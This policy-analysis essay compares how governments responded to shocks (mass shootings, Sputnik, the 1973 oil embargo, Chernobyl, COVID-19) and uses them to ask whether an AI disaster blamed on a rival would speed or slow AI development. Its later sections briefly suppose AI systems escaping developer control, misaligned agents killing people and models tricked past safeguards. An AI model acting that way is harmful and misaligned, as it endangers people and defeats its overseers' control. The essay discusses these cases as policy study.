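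The change is clearer in Maine, which has many gun owners and had weak gun laws. In June 2023 the Democratic-controlled legislature rejected a 72-hour waiting period and wider background checks. On 25 October a gunman killed 18 people at a bowling alley and a bar in Lewiston. Within six months the same legislators passed a 72-hour waiting period and extended background checks to more private sales. Janet Mills, the Democratic governor, proposed the wider checks, but let the waiting period become law without her signature and vetoed a ban on bump stocks. Voters added a red flag law in 2025, and Giffords reports that attempts to repeal that law and the waiting period failed in 2026.

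Maine's legislature had nearly the same members for both votes, so the state is unusually good evidence that a shooting can change what a legislature passes. Maine also fits the exception Luca and colleagues found for shootings with ten or more deaths.

Virginia tightened its gun laws only after an election changed control of the legislature. After a gunman killed 12 people in a municipal building in Virginia Beach in May 2019, Ralph Northam, the Democratic governor, called a special session on guns. The Republican majority ended it after about 90 minutes without voting on a bill. Democrats won both chambers that November, and the new legislature passed universal background checks and a red flag law in 2020. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the gun-control group Everytown helped to elect the Democratic majority. A study of the following year would record the restrictions but attribute them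 to a legislature that was not in office at the time of the shooting.

Virginia tightened its gun laws again without a new massacre to prompt it. Giffords reports that in April 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, signed a large package that included a ban on selling assault weapons and a higher minimum age for buying handguns. The legislature had passed many of these bills before, but her Republican predecessor had vetoed them.

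### Shootings in 2025 and 2026

The newest Republican case is Florida, where a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. On 15 May 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis signed House Bill 757, which lets public colleges and universities set up their own guardian programmes, in which trained staff carry guns. DeSantis described it as a continuation of the state's work since Parkland, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis signs bill expanding armed guardian program to colleges* (2026). The bill was a small step because Florida had already armed school staff for eight years, so the university shooting probably decided when it passed and what legislators said about it.

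According to WUSF's *Governor signs law expanding armed guardian program to Florida colleges and universities* (2026), the law also tightened one rule by making it a felony to fire a weapon within 1,000 feet of a campus, and it requires colleges to plan for attacks and train staff to notice mental health problems. Luca and colleagues would probably have left it out as a mixed law, like the 2018 act, and the shooting killed too few people to appear in their data.

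Other Republican legislatures have responded without changing who can get or carry a gun. After a student killed four people at Apalachee High School in Georgia in September 2024, the state passed a school safety law in 2025 that requires schools to have panic alarms and share student records faster. Louisiana chose harsher punishment. A shooting at the Mall of Louisiana in Baton Rouge in April 2026 killed a 17-year-old and wounded five other people, according to WRNO's *New Louisiana Law Raises Penalties For Public Shootings And Killings* (2026). Within weeks the legislature widened the definition of first-degree murder to cover shootings in public venues, a change that the Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Liz Murrill Announces Landmark 24 Bill Package* (2026) calls a "direct response" to the shooting.

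The same month, a man killed eight children in Shreveport in an attack on his family. WBRZ's *Shreveport man sentenced to over six years in prison for possessing gun* (2026) reports that another man had illegally possessed the gun used in the attack. None of the attorney general's 24 bills refers to this much deadlier shooting, although other legislators may have proposed bills in response.

A Senate committee had already rejected a bill by Regina Ashford Barrow, a Democrat, that would have made it a crime to leave guns unsecured where children could reach them. *Louisiana Lawmakers Reject Mandatory Storage Bill* (2026), on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, reported the defeat ten days before the Shreveport killings. The president of the Louisiana Shooting Association had compared the bill to criminalising swimming pools because children drown in them, according to WBRZ. The session ran until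 the start of June, but Giffords did not include Louisiana in its list of new storage laws later in the year. The case suggests that a high death toll does not always force legislators to act, though family killings usually get less attention than public ones.

In Oregon, where Democrats control the legislature, a 16-year-old killed three children and a teacher at Silver Rail Elementary School in Bend on 15 October 2026. Tina Kotek, the Democratic governor, told NPR it was too soon to debate gun laws, according to OPB's *Kotek says focus is on families after Bend school shooting* (2026). She was weeks from an election that polls suggested could be close. Legislators soon divided by party over what to do, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Democrats and Republicans share grief over Oregon school shooting* (2026). Oregon already has some of the strictest gun laws in the country, so campaigners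 for stricter laws have fewer obvious proposals left. It is too early to know what the legislature will do.

Texas may provide a better test in 2027. After the November midterms, legislators there filed dozens of bills to restrict gun sales and ownership (Bitonel, 2026, *Dozens of Texas gun control bills introduced after Democrats win midterms*), but such bills seldom got far in earlier sessions.

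### Why Florida tightened its laws when other Republican states did not

The table compares Florida's response to Parkland with responses to other mass shootings in states where Republicans controlled the legislature. The death tolls exclude the shooters.

| Shooting | Deaths | Legislature in session | Governor backed restrictions | Election that year | Major new restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
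| Orlando, Florida, 2016 | 49 | No | No | Yes | None |
| Parkland, Florida, 2018 | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Age limit, waiting period, red flag law |
| Santa Fe, Texas, 2018 | 10 | No | Briefly | Yes | None |
| El Paso and Odessa, Texas, 2019 | 30 | No | No | No | None |
| Dayton, Ohio, 2019 | 9 | No | Yes | No | None |
| Uvalde, Texas, 2022 | 21 | No | No | Yes | None |
| Nashville, Tennessee, 2023 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | None |

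Florida had the same governor and the same party in power after the Orlando shooting but did not tighten its gun laws, so a high death toll is clearly not enough. Markarian attributes the contrast with Parkland to the race of the victims, most of whom in Orlando were Latino. Timing is another possible explanation. The legislature had gone home three months before the Orlando attack, and its next regular session was nine months away. The Parkland shooting happened with more than three weeks of the session left, and students were lobbying legislators at the state capitol within a week.

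Distance from the shooting also matters. After Parkland, a Louisiana House committee rejected a ten-day waiting period and a ban on bump stocks, according to the Associated Press (2018). Louisiana's legislators had seen the same news coverage as Florida's, but the survivors were not their constituents.

A governor's support does not guarantee success either, as DeWine and Lee found. Unlike them, Scott also had the backing of the Republican leaders of both chambers, who could bring the package to a vote. This fits the view that control of the agenda decides what happens after a shooting, and suggests that a majority party's leaders can sometimes use that control against their party's usual position.

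The effect of an election depends on whose votes a politician needs. In 2018 Scott was running for the US Senate in a closely divided state, where he had to appeal to voters outside his party. In 2022 DeWine in Ohio and Brian Kemp in Georgia both signed permitless carry laws before facing Republican primaries. Seven cases that differ in several ways can't show which factor was decisive, and only Florida after Parkland had all the factors at once.

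Organised survivors helped tighten gun laws in Florida, but families in Nashville also organised and lost. Survivors don't always want restrictions. In October 1991 a gunman killed 23 people, including Suzanna Hupp's parents, at a Luby's cafeteria in Killeen, Texas. Hupp had left her revolver in her car because state law did not let her carry it, and she spent years campaigning for that right. The Democratic governor, Ann Richards, blocked a bill in 1993. In 1995 her Republican successor, George W. Bush, signed a law that let Texans carry concealed handguns with a permit. The state dropped the permit requirement in 2021.

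## How countries respond when a foreign rival is blamed for a shock

Nobody blamed a foreign country for the mass shootings in the gun studies, so we can't learn from those studies what happens when politicians hold a rival responsible for a shock. American officials spent more on rockets and science after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and restricted research on dangerous pathogens after COVID-19, which many of them blamed on a Chinese laboratory. Responses to the 1973 oil embargo and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident were more mixed. In all four cases governments mostly took steps that someone had already wanted, so working out what the shock changed takes some care.

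### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It was a metal ball 22 inches across with a radio transmitter, and it hurt nobody. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a 2024 book on President Eisenhower, most Americans who were worried feared the satellite less than the rocket, which looked able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

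Because Sputnik was an achievement and not a disaster, the argument about blame was over why America had come second. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who hoped to run for president, accused Eisenhower of slowing the missile programme to save money, but annual missile spending had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. The government also had a satellite programme, which it had deliberately kept separate from its military missiles. The Pentagon told Eisenhower that an army rocket could have launched a satellite at least a year earlier, but he had never considered launching one a race.

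Over the next year the government did the following:

- told the army to prepare a rocket as a backup, which launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958
- set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, a defence research agency, in February
- created the space agency NASA, under a law that Eisenhower signed in July
- began large-scale federal funding for science, mathematics and language teaching, under the National Defense Education Act, which he signed in September
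- raised the defence budget by about $2 billion, partly in response to Sputnik

Some of this built on what already existed. When NASA opened in October 1958, 8,000 of its 8,240 staff came from an aviation research agency founded during the First World War.

The education act is the clearest example of politicians using the shock to pass a policy they already wanted. In each of the three previous Congresses, the Senate had passed bills for federal education funding that then died in the House, according to a Senate history page quoted by STS Infrastructures (2021). After the launch, a committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Carl Elliott, the congressman who co-wrote the act, was holding hearings on education when he heard about Sputnik. A colleague recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal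 still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott wanted to hurry home because "This is our chance to do something." Eisenhower's officials had also started planning more support for science teaching before the launch.

Eisenhower resisted the more expensive demands. A month after Sputnik, a committee he had appointed to study civil defence reported that the country needed to spend an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year on defence. He knew from secret spy flights that the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead on long-range missiles, but couldn't say so without revealing the flights. He also saw little point in a race to the Moon, and told Republican leaders, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, John F. Kennedy committed the country to landing astronauts on the Moon. He had campaigned on the claim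 that America was falling behind.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the pressure on the United States to speed up came mostly from politicians, journalists, scientists and the defence industry. In a survey taken soon afterwards, 40% of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought, and 80% believed their country was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that these "elite voices" created the crisis. If he is right, a rival's success can speed up a technology without much public fear, as long as influential people stand to gain from the faster programme.

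### The oil embargo and the Alaska pipeline

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war against Egypt and Syria. On 16 November President Nixon signed a law that approved an 800-mile oil pipeline across Alaska and cut short the lawsuits against it. Congress had already overridden most of the environmental objections that summer, so the embargo was not the main reason it did so.

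Oil companies found a huge oilfield on Alaska's north coast in 1968, and environmental groups had been fighting the planned pipeline from it in court since 1970. In February 1973 a federal appeals court blocked the project because the builders needed a wider strip of public land than a 1920 law allowed. The pipeline could not go ahead unless Congress changed that law.

The important Senate votes came three months before the embargo:

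- On 13 July senators voted 61 to 29 against delaying the project while officials studied a route through Canada, according to LCV's *1973 Scorecard Vote*. LCV, the League of Conservation Voters, is an environmental campaign group.
- On 17 July they voted 49 to 48 to stop courts from reviewing the pipeline's permits, a vote that LCV's *Alaskan Pipeline Right of Way II* also records. Opponents tried to reopen the question, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie to stop them.

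The full bill passed the Senate 77 to 20 later the same day. It let the government issue permits "without further action" under the main federal law on environmental reviews, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 289*. The House Republican Policy Committee (1973) endorsed the House version on 31 July, and the House passed it 356 to 60 two days later.

By October the two chambers only had to agree on a final text. The embargo probably hurried them and made it harder to vote no, since Senate opposition fell from 20 votes to 5. It may also have protected the ban on court review, which had survived by a single vote. But Congress was already impatient with the lawsuits, and fuel shortages had begun before any foreign government cut off supplies.

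France is a better example of a country that sped up a technology because of the embargo. In March 1974 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan to build nuclear reactors much faster, so that the country would depend less on imported oil. Engineers at the state electricity company had wanted more reactors for years, and the oil crisis gave them the political support they needed.

The embargo also led to some restraint. In January 1974 the United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save petrol. Like the pipeline and the reactors, the speed limit was meant to reduce the country's use of oil that a hostile supplier could withhold.

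### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Both the reactor's design and its operators were at fault. Western governments could therefore conclude that nuclear power in general was dangerous or that only Soviet nuclear power was.

The historian Kalmbach found in *The Meanings of a Disaster* that French and British officials blamed the Chernobyl accident on inferior Soviet technology and human error. They told the public that there was no reason to question the safety of their own reactors. The West German government similarly assured people that "no such accident can happen in Germany" because the country had no reactors of that type, according to Energy Transition's *Nuclear written off before Chernobyl* (2016).

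Western reactors did differ from the one at Chernobyl, but Kalmbach doubts that engineering was the main reason people felt safe. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the European Union ran safety tests on all its reactors, which it had not done after Chernobyl. She argues that Europeans thought a disaster in a well-organised country like Japan could also happen to them, whereas in 1986 they had thought a Soviet one could not. The same reaction has appeared in writing on AI, such as *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), which uses Chernobyl as an example of authoritarian carelessness.

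France kept building nuclear reactors after the Chernobyl accident and connected ten more to the grid by the end of 1988, according to Franchino (2012) in *The social bases to nuclear energy policies in Europe*. Britain and West Germany each connected three and Spain two, and Britain and France both started building new plants in 1988. The CIA's *European Review* (1986), written four weeks after the accident, correctly predicted that it would have little effect on the French programme. France got about 65% of its electricity from nuclear power, hoped to export its reactors, and had great confidence in its own engineers.

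None of these governments seems to have built reactors faster because of the Soviet failure. By blaming the Soviet Union, they protected their existing plans. Most of the reactors that opened in the next two years had long been under construction.

Italy turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident. In November 1987 about 65% of voters took part in a referendum, and 80% of them voted to abolish laws that supported new plants, according to the Environment and Society Portal. The government then closed its existing plants. The small Radical Party had called for such a vote in the late 1970s. After the accident, the much larger Socialist and Communist parties, which had supported nuclear power, campaigned against it. The Christian Democrats, who led the government, feared losing votes and told their supporters to follow their conscience. Italy had only a few reactors, so closing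 them cost much less than closing France's would have.

After Chernobyl, Belgium suspended its plans for a new reactor in 1988, and Austria stopped trying to repeal its ban on nuclear power. Sweden promised to close all its reactors by 2010, but the CIA analysts noted that this only reaffirmed a plan made after a 1980 referendum. In Poland, activists used the disaster to campaign against a planned nuclear power station on the Baltic coast. Nearly a million people took part in a regional referendum on it in 1990, according to London Ukrainian Review's *The Political Afterlife of a Nuclear Catastrophe*, and the government abandoned the project.

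West Germany doesn't fit clearly into either group. Its government blamed Soviet technology for Chernobyl, but a third of people in one poll had changed their minds about nuclear power, and a state government stopped a new type of reactor from opening. The country already had one of Europe's strongest anti-nuclear movements. Kalmbach, interviewed in Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance*, said that new German plants would have been doomed in the long run even without the accident. She added that no federal government used it to justify closing reactors until Social Democrats and Greens took power in 1998.

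Domestic opponents of a technology can also use a rival's disaster against it. In a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that growth in the number of reactors fell sharply worldwide after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. They also found that American fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates after the accident, and that recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against it.

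Chernobyl's effect on these groups' behaviour is clearer than its effect on the worldwide slowdown, because American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s. But the study suggests that when officials reassured the public by pointing to inferior Soviet technology, they faced well-funded campaigns for less nuclear power at home.

### COVID-19 and gain-of-function research

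COVID-19 spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019. Wuhan has a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses, and some scientists and politicians suspect the virus escaped from it. Others think it passed to people from wild or farmed animals. The evidence is inconclusive, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

The suspicion drew attention to gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They usually do this to learn how it might evolve or to help design vaccines. Some of these scientists had worried about accidents long before the pandemic, and the American government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and coronaviruses from 2014 to 2017.

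For several years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, the U.S. government did fairly little to restrict risky pathogen research. In 2022 Congress restricted funding for such research in China and some other countries. In 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that would widen official reviews of it at home. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this period as evidence that even a huge disaster may not lead to restraint. It said in August 2025 that gain-of-function research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and that the political fight over COVID-19 might have made the research harder to restrict.

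By then, the American position had changed. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and in April it put up a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace the 2024 policy with a stricter one. The 2024 policy had been due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

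The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended funding for it in the United States until a new policy was ready. In the order, Trump blamed the Biden administration for allowing the research at home and for funding research in China. His supporters could therefore see the order as a response to both a foreign rival and their domestic opponents.

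The new policy came out almost eleven months late, in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if they could seriously harm society. An independent panel must review any project that comes close to falling under this ban. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern.

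The policy is not yet fully in force. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to explain how they will apply it, and the 2025 suspension continues in the meantime. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected start, which matches the policy's shorter deadline for listing the foreign organisations it covers.

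The restrictions apply only to federally funded research, and the government says it would need a new law to stop privately funded work. They also exempt purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign organisation of concern. Other countries can continue such research.

Even so, the policy has affected research. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and these remain on hold, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature article on the dispute. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy might be too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

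In this case officials blamed a rival and restricted the technology at home, but they didn't give up on competing with China. The order promises "global leadership in biotechnology", and the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), has a section on American biotechnology "dominance". The administration treated gain-of-function research as a small, dangerous part of biology that the United States could stop without losing the wider race.

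The pandemic also led governments to develop vaccines much faster. In May 2020 Trump launched Operation Warp Speed, which spent billions of dollars on developing and manufacturing them. He later restricted experiments on pathogens, and he blamed China for the pandemic both times.

### Why some governments sped up and others held back

The table summarises how each government saw the technology in question.

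| Government and shock | Technology | Main view of it | Falling behind thought costly? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Sputnik | Rockets and satellites | Defence | Yes | Sped up |
| United States, oil embargo | Alaska pipeline | Defence against shortages | Yes | Approved it, mostly before the embargo |
| France, oil embargo | Nuclear power | Defence against shortages | Yes | Sped up |
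| France, Chernobyl | Nuclear power | Safe in French hands | Yes | Carried on as planned |
| Italy, Chernobyl | Nuclear power | Danger | No | Stopped |
| United States, COVID-19 | Gain-of-function research | Danger | Not for this research | Restricted |
| United States, COVID-19 | Vaccines | Defence | Yes | Sped up |

These four cases are too few to show how often blaming a foreign rival speeds up a technology. They are also here because people still remember them, which leaves out any shocks that governments blamed on a rival and then forgot. The rows were labelled in hindsight, too. Anyone who classes a technology as a danger or a defence already knows what the government went on to do, which makes the pattern look neater than it probably was at the time.

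Whether officials thought the technology could protect them seems to explain the outcomes better than whether they blamed a rival. American missiles could deter a Soviet attack, and French reactors could replace Arab oil. But French reactors could not protect France from the fallout of a Soviet reactor accident, and making viruses more dangerous in a Maryland lab does little to stop one from escaping a lab in Wuhan. A government therefore has less reason to copy a rival's technology when it fears an accident than when it fears the rival's weapons.

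The same technology can look like a danger or a defence. Scientists who support gain-of-function research argue that it helps them prepare for the next pandemic. They lost that argument in 2025, but a government that thought China was gaining a military advantage from such research might have decided differently.

Responses also depended on how much officials feared falling behind. After Sputnik, Eisenhower did not have this fear and spent as little as he could, while critics who did wanted him to spend far more. After Chernobyl in 1986, French officials had a nuclear industry and an electricity supply to lose, and Italian officials had much less at stake. In the gain-of-function case, hardly anyone with power in Washington thought the United States would suffer if China did more of these experiments.

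Knowing whether officials already wanted a policy is less useful for predicting the direction of the response, because nearly every shock had advocates ready on both sides, and which side got its way depended on who held power. The Biden and Trump administrations faced the same pandemic and the same suspicions about Wuhan, but only Trump's stopped the funding. Similarly, the party in control of a state tends to decide whether gun laws loosen or tighten after a shooting.

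None of these cases exactly matches an AI disaster that a government blames on a rival and answers by speeding up its own AI. Sputnik harmed nobody, the embargo was a deliberate use of economic power, and the Chernobyl accident led to less nuclear power or no change. The closest match may be poison gas in the First World War. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres. Britain condemned the attack as a breach of the laws of war, but five months later its own army released chlorine at Loos. The match is still imperfect because Ypres was a deliberate attack during a war, and British generals believed they could win ground with the same weapon.

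## The argument that an AI disaster blamed on a rival would speed development

Some people who worry about AI expect a serious disaster to make governments cautious. Others think a government that blamed a foreign rival would develop AI faster, much as American politicians pushed for more missiles and rockets after Sputnik. Their argument has five steps:

1. The disaster draws intense attention to AI.
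2. Officials and the public blame a rival state, which in American versions of the argument is usually China.
3. Officials present more capable AI at home as the best defence.
4. The people in power already favour faster development and use the moment to pursue it.
5. Anyone who proposes restraint seems to be giving way to the rival.

Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence may still be unlikely. If, for illustration, every step had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A government that badly wanted to speed up AI development might not need a foreign culprit, however. The gun research is good evidence for some of the steps but doesn't bear on others.

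### The disaster draws attention

The gun findings support this step best. Luca and colleagues found a larger rise in gun bills after heavily covered shootings, and Reny and colleagues found little public response to shootings with less coverage. An AI disaster would therefore need heavy coverage centred on AI.

Some AI disasters would not be recognized as such. Suppose an AI system running intensive care equipment killed patients in several hospitals. Reporters might at first blame a power cut in one hospital and a faulty software update in another, and move on before anyone connected the deaths. A pandemic would get plenty of attention, but investigators might never learn whether AI had helped someone design the virus. People may also get used to AI failures that get worse gradually.

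Americans probably pay more attention to a simple cyberattack that disrupts their own lives than to a sophisticated one abroad, judging by two attacks that did not depend on AI. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a technically impressive attack that drew little attention abroad. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

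### A rival gets the blame

The gun findings don't address this step. Shootings are also easier to attribute than AI disasters would be, because the police usually know within hours who fired the gun. The political argument is then about why they did it.

After an AI disaster, investigators would have to work out whether AI was involved, who made the system, and whether anyone had told it to cause harm. The answers could point to different countries, for example if Chinese hackers used an American model. Donald Hobson, replying to a 2022 forum post on this question, imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame terrorists or an accident. A year later the case against the AI is fairly convincing, but the public is unsure and has lost interest. While the cause was uncertain, officials who already distrusted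 a rival could blame it, whether or not they were right.

Some campaigners for a halt to the most advanced AI development have proposed tests of whether a disaster would lead to restraint. One, attribution, requires people to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI caused the harm. Another, backlash, requires the disaster to turn people against AI development instead of persuading them that they need more of it. The campaigners doubt that an adversary's AI attack on American infrastructure would pass the backlash test, because it would probably happen during a wider crisis and the public would be angry at the adversary and give little thought to the technology.

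People have drawn the same contrast in online discussions of AI risk. One person expected a reaction against racing if an American-made AI caused a nuclear strike on Milan while carrying out a trivial request, but thought the race could speed up if a Chinese-made AI killed millions in Taiwan to help China take control. The first disaster is an accident and the second is an act of war, so they differ in more than which country made the AI. Blame for an accident abroad might have a different effect from blame for an attack, as it did after Chernobyl.

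### More capable AI is the defence

After school shootings, Republican legislators proposed arming teachers. A similar response to an AI disaster blamed on a rival would be to build better AI at home. The gun cases show that a party can present more of a dangerous thing as protection from it, but they don't show that this argument is why the laws passed.

Officials already make this argument about AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He could make the same argument after a disaster caused by Chinese AI.

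The argument can also work without a foreign rival. In the online supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine that a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they must rush to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say it was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that leaves time for a response to come from a fairly weak system, because they think a superintelligent one would leave no survivors. The companies could then truthfully say that the AI involved was less capable than the one they wanted to build.

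How convincing this argument would be depends on the disaster. AI can find and fix weaknesses in software, so it is a reasonable defense against AI-assisted hacking. It is a much worse response to a system escaping its developer's control, since a more capable system might escape too.

### The people in power already want speed

The best-supported explanation of the gun results is that a shooting helps the majority party pass laws it already wanted. If the same holds for AI, the policy response to a disaster would depend heavily on what the people in office at the time already wanted.

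In September 2026 President Trump rejected a call from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for AI developers to slow down together. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the companies' concerns a hoax (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In June he had signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. But that month his administration also banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law, since there was no federal law on AI safety. A government that favours speed can therefore still restrict AI when it sees a threat to national security.

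People who oppose AI rules were already using competition with China as an argument against them, without waiting for a disaster. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. He gives these examples:

- Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules.
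- The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that year. Supporters said that the United States would lose to China without it, but the ban did not become law.
- OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies and investors used the same argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials at a 2017 meeting that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars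 to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Beijing faces similar pressure. Abiri notes that China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, though it kept strict content controls and compulsory security assessments. He cautions that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial, because officials there do not debate policy in public.

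Opponents of AI rules thus already have a proposal and a reason for it, and Birkland's revised theory suggests that people need both to make use of a focusing event. Supporters of restraint could prepare in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the September 11 attacks to do it, though the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan. They think politicians could likewise use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence if enough of them had prepared.

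The AI industry is also less united than the gun lobby was between 1990 and 2014. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signaled agreement. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder newer competitors. A disaster would strengthen both groups, and the gun research does not show which would gain more.

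### Is there a race?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race is largely a misconception. They say it has no finish line, because neither country could stop the other from developing AI without conquering or destroying it. They also argue that knowledge spreads so quickly that speeding up often helps a leader's competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but they think AI is different because it depends less on accumulated manufacturing skill.

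Transformer disputes the claim that China is racing to build human-level AI. China's main AI strategy does not mention human-level AI and focuses on using AI across the economy, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Several Chinese AI companies say they want to build human-level AI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

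The response to a disaster would depend more on whether officials believe in an AI race than on whether one exists. Many in both American parties do believe in it. Arbel and Tokson quote the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". They add that this belief can create a race, because each country treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more. If Chinese AI then did serious harm, officials would probably take it as proof that they had been right to race, even if China had never been trying to win.

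### Restraint looks like giving way

The gun findings have almost no bearing on this step. If Connecticut bans a rifle, Texas does not gain an advantage over it. Gun-rights supporters do argue that restrictions disarm law-abiding people while criminals keep their weapons, but a state legislature does not fear that another state will overtake it if it restricts guns.

The fear that slowing AI development would help a rival country is common in AI policy. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to Amodei's proposal within days. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the American companies' plan a "Cold War tactic". People in each country can therefore see the same proposal as a trick that benefits the other, and a disaster blamed on a foreign rival would make this suspicion worse.

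*Nuclear fallacy*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, also describes a more careful argument for racing despite the danger. Roughly, everyone would share the risk of extinction from AI but only the winner would enjoy supremacy, so each country ignores the risk and races. This reasoning depends on how much a country could reduce the risk by stopping. If its rival would continue anyway and was just as likely to cause a catastrophe alone, stopping would give up the chance of supremacy for very little safety, but if the race itself makes both sides careless, stopping could make everyone much safer.

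A disaster could change either side of this calculation. It might convince officials that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, which is a reason to stop, but it might also convince them that losing to this rival would be worse than they had thought, which is a reason to hurry. Blaming the rival for the disaster makes the second conclusion more likely, particularly after a deliberate attack.

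Some people dispute that restraint means losing. The essay *Please don't win the AI race* argues that a credible American commitment to stop would remove China's main reason to accelerate. An article in Lawfare argues that if the United States and China are now level, they should race less and cooperate more. Both arguments would be hard to make in the weeks after an attack, when officials would be least inclined to trust the other side. By contrast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

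### The case that a disaster would slow AI

The opposing prediction is that people would turn against AI, as many did against nuclear power. The pseudonymous forum user lc expected this if an AI laboratory caused a major disaster (*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, 2022). In lc's scenario, a large technology company releases a competent AI agent with badly chosen goals. Customers put it into household devices, infrastructure or military equipment, and a group of these agents kills many people.

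It would be obvious which company had sold the agent, so the bereaved would blame its engineers. Politicians would care little about protecting AI and compete to condemn the technology industry. The company would at least shut down its AI research, and Congress would create a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale. A stricter regulator would treat AI companies more like firms that want to build nuclear reactors.

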